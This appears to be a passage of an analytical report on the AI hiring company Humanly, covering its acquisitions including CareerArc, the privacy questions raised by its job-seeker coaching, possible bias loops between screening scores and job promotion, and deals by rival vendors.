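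Humanly had sold $17.9 million of a $25 million share offering by 16 April 2026, according to Innolope's *HumanlyHR Inc*, a summary of a filing with the US securities regulator. The rest may have come in before the company's own announcement in May, but that would not explain the additional $3 million. Humanly might have raised that money without announcing it, or started to count money from start-up programmes that it had left out before. Neither the company nor the press coverage gives a reason.

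### Coaching and assessing the same people

Alongside the new plan, Humanly launched JobSeeker, a beta product for job seekers. Users can practise with an AI interviewer and get feedback on their answers, body language and communication style. They can also rehearse salary negotiations and get estimates of what pay to ask for. The product also lets Humanly reach job seekers without going through an employer.

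Practice interviews are a sensible use of the technology. When the video interviewer came out, a product designer who disliked it as a screening tool suggested selling it to people preparing for real interviews. Humanly is working with Microsoft's neurodiversity hiring programme, where candidates practise explaining their thinking to an AI coach. Kumar, who has ADHD, argues that interviews often measure how people communicate under pressure instead of what they can do.

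Humanly's coaching poses a problem because employers pay the company to assess some of the same people. An applicant preparing for the cook's job might tell the coach things the restaurant chain would like to know, such as that she left her last kitchen after an argument, or that she hopes for $20 an hour but would accept $17.

Humanly's answer is to keep the two businesses separate. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026) for the coaching site, Humanly does not share a user's practice interviews, coaching sessions or profile with an employer unless the user asks it to share them with that specific employer. If Humanly follows this policy, the chain will not learn about the argument or the $17.

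The first of the policy's two weak points is an exception for "skip-the-line" products, which the policy does not describe. They presumably let users get ahead of other applicants by sending an employer material from the coaching site. Sharing would be voluntary, but people who refused might wait longer. Sharing would also be hard to reconcile with the policy's assurance that the results are for practice and are not employment decisions.

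The other weak point is training data. Humanly's staff may view recordings to improve the coaching service. The company's contracts bar its AI suppliers from training their own models on users' content, as far as the suppliers' terms allow, but the policy contains no similar promise about Humanly's own models. Using practice sessions to improve the scores it sells to employers would conflict with the separation of the two businesses, but Humanly has not explicitly ruled it out.

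Privacy rules also don't address how coaching affects the scores. Practice could make the scores more accurate by calming people who know the work but interview badly. It could also teach people to give answers that the software scores highly, so a coached cook could score higher without cooking any better. Humanly claims that offering practice and real interviews together gives employers clearer signals. It has not published evidence for this or disclosed whether the coach and the interviewer use the same questions and scoring criteria.

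Humanly could test the effect of coaching by offering it to a random half of applicants, then comparing the two groups' scores and later performance at work. Until then, an employer might want to know which applicants Humanly has coached, to interpret their scores more carefully. But telling the employer would weaken the privacy Humanly promises job seekers.

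## What changes when one company promotes jobs and screens applicants

Before the purchase, CareerArc's software stopped tracking people when they clicked through to an application form, and Humanly's usually started after they applied. One company can now track the same person from job post to hire. Stan reported the pairing of the two products, but Humanly does not appear to have announced when it will combine them, what the combination will cost, or whether screening results will influence which posts go out. Any more specific claim is an inference from what the separate products already do.

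The best hint of how job promotion and screening might work together comes from the Talent Network, a tool that employers used to get from the job board CareerBuilder and that Humanly now runs. Humanly told those employers in a guide that their candidate data, jobs and workflows had moved to its own platform. It lists automatic candidate scoring, text messages and AI chat among the new features, so the same product now scores people and sends them job matches. Humanly says the matches are based on role and location, so a low score does not seem to stop anyone from hearing about a job, though it would be a small technical step to use the scores in choosing who gets matches.

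To connect posts to hires, the software would have to attach a code to the link in each post, store the code with the application, and later check whether the employer hired that person. CareerArc could do the first step alone, but the others require candidate records, which CareerArc has told customers it does not handle. Employers that want the combined version would probably have to do the security review they have so far been able to skip with CareerArc.

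### Why employers with too many applicants might want more promotion

Humanly sells screening partly on the argument that employers have too many applicants. It may now sell promotion too because the same employer can have too many applicants for some openings and too few for others. The restaurant chain's average of 186 applications per cook's job could, for instance, come from 150 openings with 240 applications each and 50 with only 24. Promotion would be wasted on the first 150, but it might be the only way to fill some of the other 50.

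Advertising data from 2025 fit this explanation for some kinds of work. Appcast's *2026 Recruitment Marketing Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 302 million clicks on job ads from nearly 1,200 US employers. In technology, the median share of clicks that led to an application was 7.14%, almost 14% higher than the year before. The share fell in healthcare, hospitality and the skilled trades. Appcast attributes labour shortages in hospitality and the trades to immigration policy. Joveo (2026) reported that applicants per job had grown up to ninefold since November 2022, while jobs that were tied to a location and required a licence remained short of applicants. Joveo's finding fits healthcare better than hospitality, where fewer jobs require a licence.

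Both companies sell recruitment advertising and benefit when employers believe that applicants are scarce. Sources without that interest offer mixed evidence of scarcity. SHRM (2026) found that more than two in three organisations struggled to fill openings in 2026, but that the median time to fill a non-executive job had fallen from the previous year. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that the US job openings rate rose from a low of 4% in December 2025 to 4.6% in October 2026, and that finance and professional services led October's openings. A count of openings doesn't show how many people apply, so hourly jobs may still be hard to fill in some towns. But the recent growth in demand does not seem to come mainly from the kind of work Humanly specialises in.

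Local shortages are therefore a convincing reason for hospitals and individual branches, and a weaker one for hourly work in general. A combined product could also help with these shortages, because CareerArc's software has the list of open jobs and Humanly's has the number of applicants who passed the screening for each. It could promote the cook's job at a branch with three suitable applicants and stop promoting it at a branch with thirty.

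Promotion could also bring in people who suit the job better. Employers have reason to pay for that, because more applicants do not always make hiring cheaper. In technology, the median cost per hire reported by Appcast rose from $1,364 in 2024 to $2,795 in 2025, although the cost per application was fairly ordinary. Joveo found that recruiters often hired from the first applicants and never reached better candidates further back in the queue.

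Software that screens every applicant removes the queue, so a good cook who applies late has a better chance. This is probably the best argument for selling the two products together, since an employer can afford to attract more applicants if screening them costs little. But at Humanly's list prices, 100 more AI interviews cost between $300 and $3,000, which Humanly earns whether or not the applicants are suitable. A vendor that charges per interview therefore has little financial reason to stop a job post that attracts the wrong people, unlike one that charges per hire and has to bear the cost of interviewing them.

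CareerArc's headline results count clicks and shares of applicants, so they don't measure whether its posts attract better-suited people. Applicants also adapt to screening in ways that make matching harder. HR Dive (2026) cites a Monster report in which 77% of US candidates worried that employers would filter out their CVs before a person read them. As a result, candidates wrote longer CVs that were less tailored to the job, and recruiters had more work.

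Humanly has its own reason to want more applicants, because it plans to build a database of already interviewed job seekers. Kumar told the University of Washington Information School that Humanly had reached 3.5% of the US labour force. Appcast puts the labour force at about 170 million, so 3.5% would be about 6 million people, roughly in line with the more than 5 million interviews Humanly claims.

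At its present size, CareerArc would add little to this. HireSocial recorded 4.2 million job clicks in 2025. If those clicks led to applications at Appcast's median rate at the end of that year, 5.19%, they would produce about 218,000 applications. Humanly conducts that many interviews in 24 days, and its partnerships with job marketplaces could bring in far more people. Even 218,000 may be too high, because Appcast's rate comes from paid ads on job boards, and people who click on a post while scrolling may apply less often.

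The database doesn't show why an employer would pay for promotion it doesn't need. But employers that pay Humanly per hire may not have to decide how much promotion to buy. The restaurant chain would ask Humanly for a cook, and Humanly would decide how much to promote the job. The chain would never have to deal with the unsuitable applicants.

### Two lists of customers

A simpler motive is access to CareerArc's customers. CareerArc claims more than 300 hiring teams, while Humanly has more than 120 customers. If 30 of those hiring teams bought Humanly's screening, Humanly's customer count would grow by up to a quarter. The opportunity may be smaller, because some employers could already be customers of both companies and a hiring team could be one department of a larger employer.

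Humanly could sell screening to CareerArc's customers and posts to its own, but the screening sales would be worth much more. A year of AI interviews would cost the restaurant chain at least three times as much as HireSocial's Growth plan.

Some of CareerArc's customers will not want its job promotion connected to Humanly's AI screening. In the Morgan McKinley survey that Stan cites, 36% of employers across seven markets did not use AI to hire. Employers that chose CareerArc because it had no access to their applicants' data may be especially reluctant. Still, the customer list is a better explanation for the purchase than the database, and Humanly can profit from those customers without connecting the products.

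### From cost per click to cost per hire

Connecting the products would let an employer judge a job post by the people hired through it. In an example with invented figures, a restaurant chain spends $600 on each of two posts.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $600 | $600 |
| Clicks | 300 | 120 |
| Cost per click | $2 | $5 |
| Hires | 3 | 6 |
| Cost per hire | $200 | $100 |

A manager who sees only the clicks would put more money into Post A. A system that combines click and hiring data would show that Post B is the better choice because it costs half as much per cook hired.

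Job promotion can, however, be linked to hires without one company owning both services. Appcast's report tracks candidates through screening, interview and offer to hire, with the median cost rising from $0.83 per click to $1,053 per hire. An employer with a capable analyst could also tag the links in its posts and count the hires in its own ATS. Joint ownership would mainly help employers that have nobody to do this.

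Dividing Appcast's median cost per hire, $1,053, by its median cost per click, $0.83, gives about 1,270 clicks per hire. This is only a rough guide, because the two medians may not cover the same employers and the clicks come from paid ads. HireSocial's posts average three clicks each, so at that rate the chain would get one hire from about 420 posts. Evidence would therefore build up slowly, and the chain could not judge a single post by its hires.

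Even the invented example has too few hires to show which post was better value. If the two were equally good value, chance would split nine hires six to three, or more unevenly, about half the time. The chain could instead compare large groups of posts, such as all posts on employees' profiles and all posts on company pages. Or it could use a result that comes sooner and more often than a hire, most obviously passing the screening, which Humanly's software already records.

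### When screening scores steer promotion

Although HireSocial cannot pick individual viewers, software could identify which captions, profiles and social networks bring in applicants with high scores, and use those more often. The chain would get more suitable cooks for its money if the scores are accurate, but any bias in them would also affect people who have not applied.

A waiter at the chain may have many friends who learned English as adults. If the interview software marked them down for their accents, posts on the waiter's profile would seem to attract weak applicants. The system would then post there less often, and fewer of those friends would hear about the next job, even though nobody at the chain had decided to exclude them.

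The usual check on selection rates, the four-fifths rule, could miss this. In another invented example, women are 90% as likely as men to see a post, and women who apply pass the screening at 85% of the men's rate. If men and women who see the post are equally likely to apply, a woman is 76.5% as likely as a man to see it, apply and pass (0.90 × 0.85). That is below the rule's 80% threshold, but the rule would not flag it because it does not cover exposure, and the screening figure alone is above 80%.

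Feedback could then widen the gap, for example, if the software chose the next posts to reach an audience that matched the mix of people who had passed screening.

| Round | Relative exposure | Relative selection rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.765 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

By the third round, women would have little more than half the chance men have, but the selection rates the employer checks would not have changed. The effect would probably be weaker with real software, because social networks and people's contacts also determine who sees a post. An employer could also limit it by sending out some posts regardless of the scores.

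At a Barcelona employment agency, an overall comparison hid unequal results. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The agency's staff searched a commercial platform for candidates and then drew up shortlists by hand. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, the agency shortlisted women at 78.6% of the men's rate. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were missing from the pipeline altogether, which a comparison of selection rates cannot show.

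In the same audit, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, which is evidence that such gaps don't always grow. Because people chose the search terms and reviewed the candidates, the Barcelona figures can't show how an automatic loop between scores and posts would behave.

The agency could not find out how the platform matched candidates to jobs, and the platform kept no record of whom its searches had left out. Humanly's customers could face the same problem if the company kept its rules for choosing posts secret. But Humanly would have data on both posts and screening, so it could check more of the process than either company could before the acquisition. It would still need to know who had seen the posts, and much of that information belongs to the social networks.

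### How platforms distribute paid job ads

Researchers have studied unequal exposure mostly in paid ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the auction that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses to choose an ad for each user. For each ad, Meta multiplies the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, and then adds a score for the ad's quality. The ad with the highest total wins.

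A small difference in the estimated chance of a click can decide who sees a job ad. Suppose the chain's ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.1, and Meta's software estimates a 3% chance that a man will click and a 2% chance that a woman will. The ad's total is then 0.40 for the man and 0.30 for the woman. If a rival ad has a total of 0.35 for both, Meta shows the man the cook's job and the woman the rival ad. This can happen even if the chain asked Meta to show its ad to everyone.

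Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Facebook in 2019. They bought job ads aimed at the same audience and compared who saw them. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% women, while ads for lumber industry jobs reached one that was 90% men.

One objection was that men and women might differ in their qualifications for these jobs. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed it in 2021 by pairing ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies that employed different proportions of women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's and Instacart, a grocery delivery company. They found differences by sex on Facebook that qualifications could not explain, but found none on LinkedIn.

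Meta has since introduced software that adjusts bids while an ad is running, so that the people who see the ad better match the audience it could have reached. Meta did this under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing ads, and voluntarily extended it to job ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system by running the same ads with and without the adjustment. The adjustment reduced the imbalance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. When the researchers split the budget between groups themselves, the ads reached more people in every group than with Meta's method, at a lower cost.

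The settlement's targets also allow large differences. The looser target permits a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the audience an ad could have reached and the audience it did reach. If half of the possible audience are women, an ad shown 59% to men and 41% to women would meet that target. Women's relative exposure would be about 0.69, compared with 0.90 in the earlier example. The stricter target of five points would keep it above 0.8, but Meta has to meet that target for a smaller share of housing ads.

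In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that Meta had discriminated by sex in how Facebook showed job ads. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October and called the practice indirect discrimination. Both cases drew on test ads bought by the campaign group Global Witness. Neither decision is binding like a court judgment, but both treated Meta as responsible for how the ads were distributed. Complaints from organisations matter because individuals rarely know which job ads they were not shown. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that women might not realise a job ad campaign has excluded them.

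### What carries over to ordinary posts

HireSocial's posts are unpaid and don't compete in an ad auction, so the findings apply to them only in part. But social networks also rank unpaid posts partly by how likely each user is to respond. If the ranking software predicts that men are more likely to click on kitchen jobs, it could show the cook's job to more men for much the same reason as the ad system does. The audits do not show how large that effect would be.

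An ordinary post on an employee's profile also starts with that person's contacts, a source of imbalance that the researchers deliberately removed from the audits by giving both ads in each pair the same possible audience. If the chain's cooks are mostly men and their contacts are too, the audience will be uneven before any ranking. Meta's adjustment would not correct this, because it applies to ads that advertisers label as housing, employment or credit. The reassuring result for LinkedIn's ads in 2021 is also weak evidence about ordinary posts there.

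Ordinary posts are also harder to audit than ads. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning (2025)* describes how researchers run their own ads and use the platforms' reporting tools to study who receives them. They cannot easily do the same with posts from thousands of employees' profiles, each of which has different contacts.

The findings apply much more directly when an employer pays to promote its most successful posts, as CareerArc says many customers do. If a post did well mainly among men, the employer would be paying to promote a post chosen for its appeal to men, and the ad system could add an imbalance of its own.

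The restaurant chain could look for such problems without knowing who saw each post. It could compare the applicants from each type of post with the local workforce, much as Galdón-Clavell did in Barcelona. Humanly could also publish a random fifth of the posts without using the screening scores. If those posts brought in more women or older people who suited the job than the rest did, the chain would have good evidence that the scores were narrowing its audience.

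## Earlier purchases by Humanly and its rivals

Humanly had bought five other companies before CareerArc. What happened to their products gives CareerArc's customers a rough idea of what to expect.

### Humanly's purchases since 2024

Humanly bought Teamable, a San Francisco start-up, in May 2024. Teamable's software searched for candidates, ranked applicants and included a CRM, a database for keeping in touch with people an employer might hire later. Humanly (2024) promised to integrate all this into its own platform. Teamable's chief executive, Matthew Raymond, joined Humanly as vice president of product, according to GeekWire. The Teamable name is still in use, at least on its own privacy policy. A year after the purchase, GeekWire named it as one reason Humanly was investing in mock interviews and career advice for job seekers. Humanly now offers both through JobSeeker.

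In October 2025 Humanly announced that it was buying Sprockets, Qualifi and HourWork. Sprockets, from Charleston, South Carolina, sold hiring software and a mobile app for branch managers, and its users included McDonald's, Chick-fil-A and Taco Bell. Qualifi, from Indiana, automated phone screening with questions that recruiters recorded in advance. HourWork, from Boston, helped employers train and keep hourly workers.

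Humanly's guide for employers using CareerBuilder's old Talent Network shows a Sprockets dashboard. Sprockets also ranks these employers' applicants, using "success profiles" in which the employer describes the traits it wants for each job. Humanly had therefore kept the product and was using it to take on new customers. Qualifi's technology probably went into the voice interviews that Humanly now sells. The guide also lists messages and feedback requests for new employees, which may come from HourWork, but Sprockets had its own text-message tool for the same purpose.

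Humanly bought Anthill, a Chicago company, in spring 2026, a week after announcing its latest funding round. Anthill's software sends messages to frontline workers in 75 languages and automates some of their managers' tasks. GeekWire reported that Anthill had raised about $10 million from investors and that the terms of the sale were not public.

With Anthill, Humanly owned three products for keeping in touch with hourly workers after they are hired. Maintaining all three would be expensive, and Humanly committed to running Anthill's platform only "in the near term". Employers that use Anthill will probably have to move to another product eventually.

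### CareerBuilder's customers and the count of purchases

The Talent Network customers moved to Humanly on 30 June 2026, probably as a transfer of service and not a purchase of the business, though one company may have paid the other. Humanly's guide calls the change a transition and describes Humanly as "servicing" the customers under their existing CareerBuilder contracts, so nobody had to sign a new one. That wording fits an arrangement in which CareerBuilder keeps the contracts and Humanly runs the software. But Humanly also promised never to change the price, which would be strange for a contractor that didn't control the price.

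The price promise is generous, because at 3% inflation a price that never changes loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years. Humanly presumably hopes to earn more by selling these employers other products, which the guide describes as optional.

Stan counts CareerArc as Humanly's fifth purchase since the start of 2025, leaving out the Talent Network. The other four are Sprockets, Qualifi, HourWork and Anthill. Humanly bought Teamable before 2025, which brings the total to six.

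The figure of five depends on how one counts. Sprockets had bought HourWork in 2024, according to Hypepotamus' *Humanly Acquires Sprockets to Build AI Hiring Platform*, so Humanly got both companies from the same owner. If they count as two purchases, CareerArc could also count as two, because it had bought the video company Lumina in 2024. If each seller counts once, Humanly has made four purchases since the start of 2025 and five in all.

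### Why the staff stayed at about 50

Humanly has reported roughly the same number of employees after most of its purchases. The figures up to April 2026 come from GeekWire and the last one from Stan.

| Date | Occasion | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Purchase of Teamable | Just under 50 |
| May 2025 | $7 million funding round | 36 |
| October 2025 | Purchase of Sprockets, Qualifi and HourWork | Just over 50 |
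| April 2026 | $25 million funding round | About 50 |
| October 2026 | Purchase of CareerArc | 50 |

Humanly's headcount fell by about a quarter in the year after the Teamable deal, while its revenue tripled. Headcount then rose by about 15 people when Humanly bought three companies at once, and hardly changed after it bought Anthill. If Humanly had kept everyone from the companies it bought, its headcount should have grown with each purchase, unless many of its own employees left.

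GeekWire reported in October 2025 that Humanly was hiring only some of the staff of Sprockets, Qualifi and HourWork, which suggests that it mainly wanted their products and customers. Hypepotamus reported that the whole Sprockets team would stay. The two reports can both be true if the staff who weren't hired worked at Qualifi and HourWork.

But the totals don't show who left. An increase of 15 could mean that 15 people joined and nobody left, or that 30 joined and 15 of Humanly's earlier employees left. The totals also leave out contractors, and we would need to know the size of each acquired company before its sale to work out what share of the staff Humanly kept. If Sprockets, Qualifi and HourWork had only 20 employees between them, Humanly would have kept most of them by taking on 15.

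CareerArc is the only purchase for which both the company's headcount and the number of employees who joined the buyer are public. Humanly took on nine of CareerArc's 13 employees (69%), so it doesn't appear to have bought only software. It is unclear whether the 50 employees that Stan reported include those nine. If they don't, Humanly now has 59.

### How a roll-up can pay

Kumar called the 2025 purchases "a roll-up strategy". A roll-up can make money because a small software company has to pay for its own sales staff, accountants, servers and security checks, however few customers it has. A buyer that already has these can serve the same customers for less.

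Whether the buyer profits then depends on how many customers stay. In a hypothetical example, a buyer pays $1 million for a company with $1 million in yearly revenue and cuts the cost of serving customers to half of revenue. If 90% of the revenue remains each year, the buyer makes about $1.2 million in the first three years, which more than covers the price. If only 70% remains each year, it makes about $770,000 in that time and doesn't break even until the sixth year.

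Staff cuts lower the cost of serving customers, but they may also remove the people who understood the product and took customers' calls. The buyer can make up for some losses by selling its other products to the remaining customers.

A roll-up can also benefit the buyer by raising its valuation. Investors often value a software company at a multiple of its revenue, and they tend to use a higher multiple for larger or faster-growing companies. If the buyer in the example is worth five times its revenue, the $1 million of revenue it bought for $1 million adds $5 million to its value on paper. This works only as long as investors treat revenue the company bought like revenue it won itself. A careful investor would ask for the two figures separately, since bought revenue stops growing when the purchases stop.

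Humanly's sequence of deals fits this pattern, though this doesn't prove valuation was the motive. When Humanly bought the three companies in October 2025, it was already planning to raise money in the first half of 2026, according to WorkTech's *Humanly’s bold roll-up to become a comprehensive AI Hiring platform*.

Humanly probably paid little cash in 2025. It had raised $24 million since its founding, and Sprockets alone had raised $10 million in one round in 2022. Either Humanly paid largely in its own shares, or the sellers accepted less than their investors had put in. Paying in shares would have been attractive because Humanly's valuation had doubled between its 2023 and 2025 funding rounds.

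WorkTech thought the strategy sensible but doubted whether so small a team could integrate three companies, and wrote that the next 12 months would show whether it could. During those months Humanly bought Anthill, took over the Talent Network and, at the end, bought CareerArc. Each addition brings in customers but also adds to the integration work.

### Workday and Paradox

In August 2025, Workday agreed to buy Paradox, one of Humanly's main rivals, whose chatbot answers applicants' questions and schedules their interviews (Workday, 2025). It was the biggest recent deal in Humanly's market. Workday sells software for managing staff and finances to more than 11,000 organisations. It already had an ATS, Workday Recruiting, and had bought HiredScore, whose AI matches candidates to jobs, but it was weaker in high-volume hiring, where many applicants use a phone and expect a quick reply.

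Workday and Paradox did not disclose the price of their deal at the time, according to ITPro's *Workday snaps up AI-powered conversation recruitment platform, Paradox*. GeekWire later put it at $1 billion. Paradox (2025) had reported nearly 1,000 clients that February, including Chipotle, General Motors and Nestlé, so Workday paid about $1 million per client. The existing clients alone would be hard to accept as justification for that price.

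The price makes more sense if Workday can sell Paradox to its own customers. If 1% of them bought it, Paradox would gain 110 new clients, almost as many as Humanly has in total. The analyst Josh Bersin's *Sourcing and Recruiting*, a collection of article summaries, describes the deal as a possible way for Workday to sell more of its products to employers of frontline workers. Paradox would then bring in customers for payroll and staff records as well.

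Workday might instead have built a chatbot itself. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Workday buys Paradox to build out its recruiting suite, delivers strong Q2*, had expected Workday to develop its hiring software in-house. He also pointed to SAP, another large supplier of business software, which had recently bought the ATS company SmartRecruiters. Workday completed the purchase of Paradox on 1 October 2025, less than six weeks after announcing it, and began selling Paradox's software to its customers the same day.

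Workday also continued to offer the chatbot through Paradox, so employers using another company's ATS could still buy it (Workday, 2025). But Workday has less reason than an independent Paradox would to improve the chatbot's connections to rival systems.

The deal made one of Humanly's rivals part of Workday, which supplies many large employers with their applicant tracking systems. Humanly's software has to exchange data with those systems to serve those employers. Workday could make this easy or difficult, though nothing in its announcements suggests that it plans to obstruct anyone.

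### Dayforce and Ribbon AI

Dayforce sells software for payroll, working hours and staff records. On 23 October 2026, nine days after the report of Humanly's purchase, it agreed to buy Ribbon AI, a Toronto company whose AI interviewer talks to applicants by voice or video (Dayforce, 2026). Dayforce wanted to add Ribbon's interviewer to the AI recruiting tools it was already building.

Dayforce and Ribbon AI did not disclose a price or closing date for Dayforce's purchase of Ribbon, according to *Dayforce to acquire Ribbon AI to bolster AI recruitment capabilities* (Nichols, 2026). Ribbon, founded in 2022, raised $8.2 million in early 2025. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought Dayforce for $12.3 billion earlier in 2026, so Ribbon is likely to be a small addition.

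Among these purchases, Ribbon is the closest match to Humanly's AI interviewer. It claims hundreds of customers and more than a million completed interviews. Humanly claims more than 5 million interviews, though that count probably includes screening by text. Ribbon's software writes the questions and the scoring guide from the job description and relevant past interviews, then scores the transcript.

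About 90% of Ribbon's customers use its recommended settings. Few employers will therefore need a custom version, which makes the product cheap to add to Dayforce's software. It also means Ribbon's defaults shape how hundreds of employers assess people, and they will affect more employers once Dayforce sells the interviews to its own customers.

### Radancy and myInterview

Radancy's older business is recruitment marketing, including career sites and job advertising. In September 2025 it bought myInterview, which sells AI screening and video interviews. Humanly, which assessed applicants, did the reverse when it bought CareerArc, which promoted jobs.

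myInterview had 170 client organisations in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to UNLEASH's *Radancy expands agentic AI capabilities with myInterview acquisition* (2025), which reported no price. Radancy's chief executive, Michelle Abbey, gave UNLEASH much the same reasons that Kumar gives for Humanly's software: employers have too many applicants, lose some of them along the way, and spend too much time on repetitive work. Radancy had also bought two other companies in 2023, the hiring events company Brazen and the start-up Asendify.

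Radancy's deal makes the reasoning behind Humanly's more credible, because a company from the other end of the hiring process also decided to combine promotion with screening. It doesn't show that the combination works, since both vendors may have been following the same trend.

### How LinkedIn built its own tool

LinkedIn developed its AI recruiting agent, Hiring Assistant, in-house. According to ERE Weekly, LinkedIn tested the software internally and began a pilot with a handful of customers in October 2024. In September 2025, it made the agent available to all customers as a paid add-on to its existing product for recruiters. The pilot alone took 11 months, much longer than Workday took to complete its purchase of Paradox. ERE Weekly attributes the caution to LinkedIn's size, because a fault that would go unnoticed at a start-up could disrupt the work of hundreds of thousands of recruiters.

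LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant 2, announced in September 2026, adds a memory of earlier searches and hires. A recruiter who asks for a product manager may get people who live near the office and have mid-level retail experience, because the recruiter hired people like that before. The software also uses a person's activity on LinkedIn, their answers to earlier messages and whether they have marked themselves as open to work to estimate how likely they are to reply (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot*).

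These functions explain why LinkedIn had less need to buy a company. It already had the profiles, the recruiters and a record of how people respond to messages, which no start-up could have sold it. Its owner, Microsoft, also had a partnership with OpenAI, which ERE Weekly says gave LinkedIn a head start on the AI. Humanly has about 50 employees and no social network, so it could not have reached job seekers the same way.

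A memory of past hires can narrow the search. If the restaurant chain has always recruited its managers from two rival chains, the software may keep suggesting people from those two and be less likely to suggest a good candidate from a hotel kitchen. The recruiter can ask for different candidates, but has to notice the pattern first.

Hutchinson reported that the new version was available at the announcement, while Pin, which sells a competing product, gave the date as November 2026. Pin also reported that the new version would screen candidates by voice at no extra cost to existing English-language customers. If so, LinkedIn is moving into Humanly's business, at least for office jobs, and can offer such screening without charging per interview, which Humanly does. The CareerArc deal also made Humanly more dependent on LinkedIn, because HireSocial publishes there.

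### One connected system or separate tools

When Humanly bought Teamable, it argued for one system on the grounds that separate tools scatter an employer's data and give recruiters more work. The restaurant chain might use different software to post the cook's job, screen applicants, interview them, schedule meetings and message new employees. If the cook changes her phone number, somebody may have to correct it in several places. If her interview invitation never arrives, the screening and scheduling companies can blame each other, whereas with a single supplier the chain knows whom to call.

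Several analysts agree that the market is moving in this direction. Aptitude Research's *Radancy’s Acquisition of myInterview* argues that CRM, scheduling and interview tools are "no longer standalone categories". WorkTech sees a preference for unified platforms and adds that AI works better when it can draw on all of an employer's data. Bersin made a similar argument about large employers, but in a Radancy press release, which was unlikely to include criticism.

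Connecting each of the chain's five tools to every other would take ten connections, but connecting all five to the ATS takes only five, which weakens the argument from the number of connections. However, the tools can then share only what the ATS can store. If it has a field for an interview score but none for the post that brought the applicant in, the chain loses the information it needs to compare posts by hires.

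Although they buy from one company, Humanly's customers may be using software that six different teams wrote, with separate databases and logins, until Humanly integrates it. Customers also have to do some of the work. The Talent Network's move was meant to cause no disruption, but employers needed new logins and had to update old links to their career pages. Humanly held help sessions twice a week for those who wanted a walkthrough.

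An employer that buys separate tools can replace the weakest one. If an AI interviewer scores cooks inaccurately, a restaurant chain can cancel that contract and keep its job posts and scheduling. 7-Eleven appears on the client lists of both Paradox and myInterview, so even a large company may use more than one supplier, perhaps in different countries or at different times. myInterview was built to work with any applicant tracking system, which suggests that tools can connect well without a common owner.

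The cost of depending on one supplier can be estimated from the cost of leaving it. Suppose the chain would have to spend $40,000 to move its data, set up new connections and train its managers. Over a two-year contract, the supplier could charge up to $20,000 a year more than an equally good rival before leaving became worthwhile. Replacing a single tool might cost $10,000, which would limit the extra charge for that tool to $5,000 a year. The chain would have to weigh this lower limit against the yearly cost of keeping separate tools connected.

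Promises about prices only partly reduce the risk. When Humanly bought the three companies in 2025, it told their customers that prices, contracts and existing tools would stay the same. WorkTech, which reported the promise, didn't say how long it would last, whereas Humanly later made a permanent promise to Talent Network customers. Such promises also don't prevent a supplier from putting its improvements into a newer product and charging customers to switch.

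A single supplier is probably the better choice for a small chain with no technical staff, if the supplier's products really work together and the chain can take its data when it leaves. A large employer with people who can maintain the connections between tools has more to gain from choosing each one separately. Either could reduce the risk by signing a short contract and asking for an export of its data, including interview transcripts, before it needs one.

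How customers fare after such deals matters more than any of these arguments, but the analysts commented when the deals were announced, before anyone could know. A good study would track prices, faults and time to fill a job over time, comparing employers whose supplier was acquired with similar employers whose supplier was not. Looking only at the first group would be misleading, since a weak job market can shorten the time to fill a job regardless of who owns the software.

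Humanly must already have some renewal figures, because any Sprockets, Qualifi or HourWork customer with a one-year contract from before the October 2025 deal has since had to decide whether to renew. CareerArc's customers could ask how many of them renewed, and at what price, before their own contracts run out.

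## Tests of AI interviews and AI screening

Prem Kumar, Humanly's chief executive, argues that many applicants would hear nothing back without AI interviews, a claim researchers could test. When a commenter on LinkedIn called Humanly's video interviewer too impersonal in 2025, Kumar replied that the real choice was between an AI and being ignored, according to GeekWire's *Meet your AI interviewer*. He also cited a figure that only about 5% of candidates get to talk to a human interviewer.

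The other claim is about neurodivergent applicants, such as people with autism or ADHD. Kumar suggested in GeekWire's *Humanly raises $25M to put AI to work for job seekers* that an AI interviewer "might bias against them less than humans in some cases". He mentioned data on bias in human interviews, but those data can't show how an AI would treat the same people.

FairNow's 2024 evaluation of Humanly's chatbot still appears to be the only public outside test of a Humanly product. None of the experiments and audits described below tested Humanly's software.

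### Evidence that would support Kumar's claims

If 5% of the restaurant chain's 186 applicants for a cook's job reach a human interviewer, about nine people get an interview. Humanly's software could interview the other 177, but the chain would still hire only one cook, so most of them would be interviewed and then rejected. An automatic email could also give them a reply, without taking up their time. Kumar's claim therefore matters much more if the interview gives overlooked applicants a real chance of getting the job.

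The chain could test this at a random half of its branches by inviting everyone its recruiters had passed over to an AI interview and having the branch manager meet the best of them. After a few hundred openings, the chain could count how many of its new cooks had first been passed over and compare the cooks' work at the two sets of branches. It could also ask the rejected applicants whether the interview had been worth their time.

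Testing the claim about neurodivergent applicants would require an experiment that randomly assigns neurodivergent and other applicants to a human or an AI interviewer. Suppose the human interviewers pass 50% of the other applicants and 30% of the neurodivergent ones, while the AI passes 50% and 40%. The gap would be half as large with the AI. But passing applicants at random would remove the gap, so the researchers would also have to check whether the people who passed could do the job.

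Such a study is difficult because many applicants do not disclose a diagnosis. Microsoft's neurodiversity hiring programme, where candidates already practise with Humanly's AI coach, might be a good place to run one.

### AI interviewers and human decisions in the Philippines

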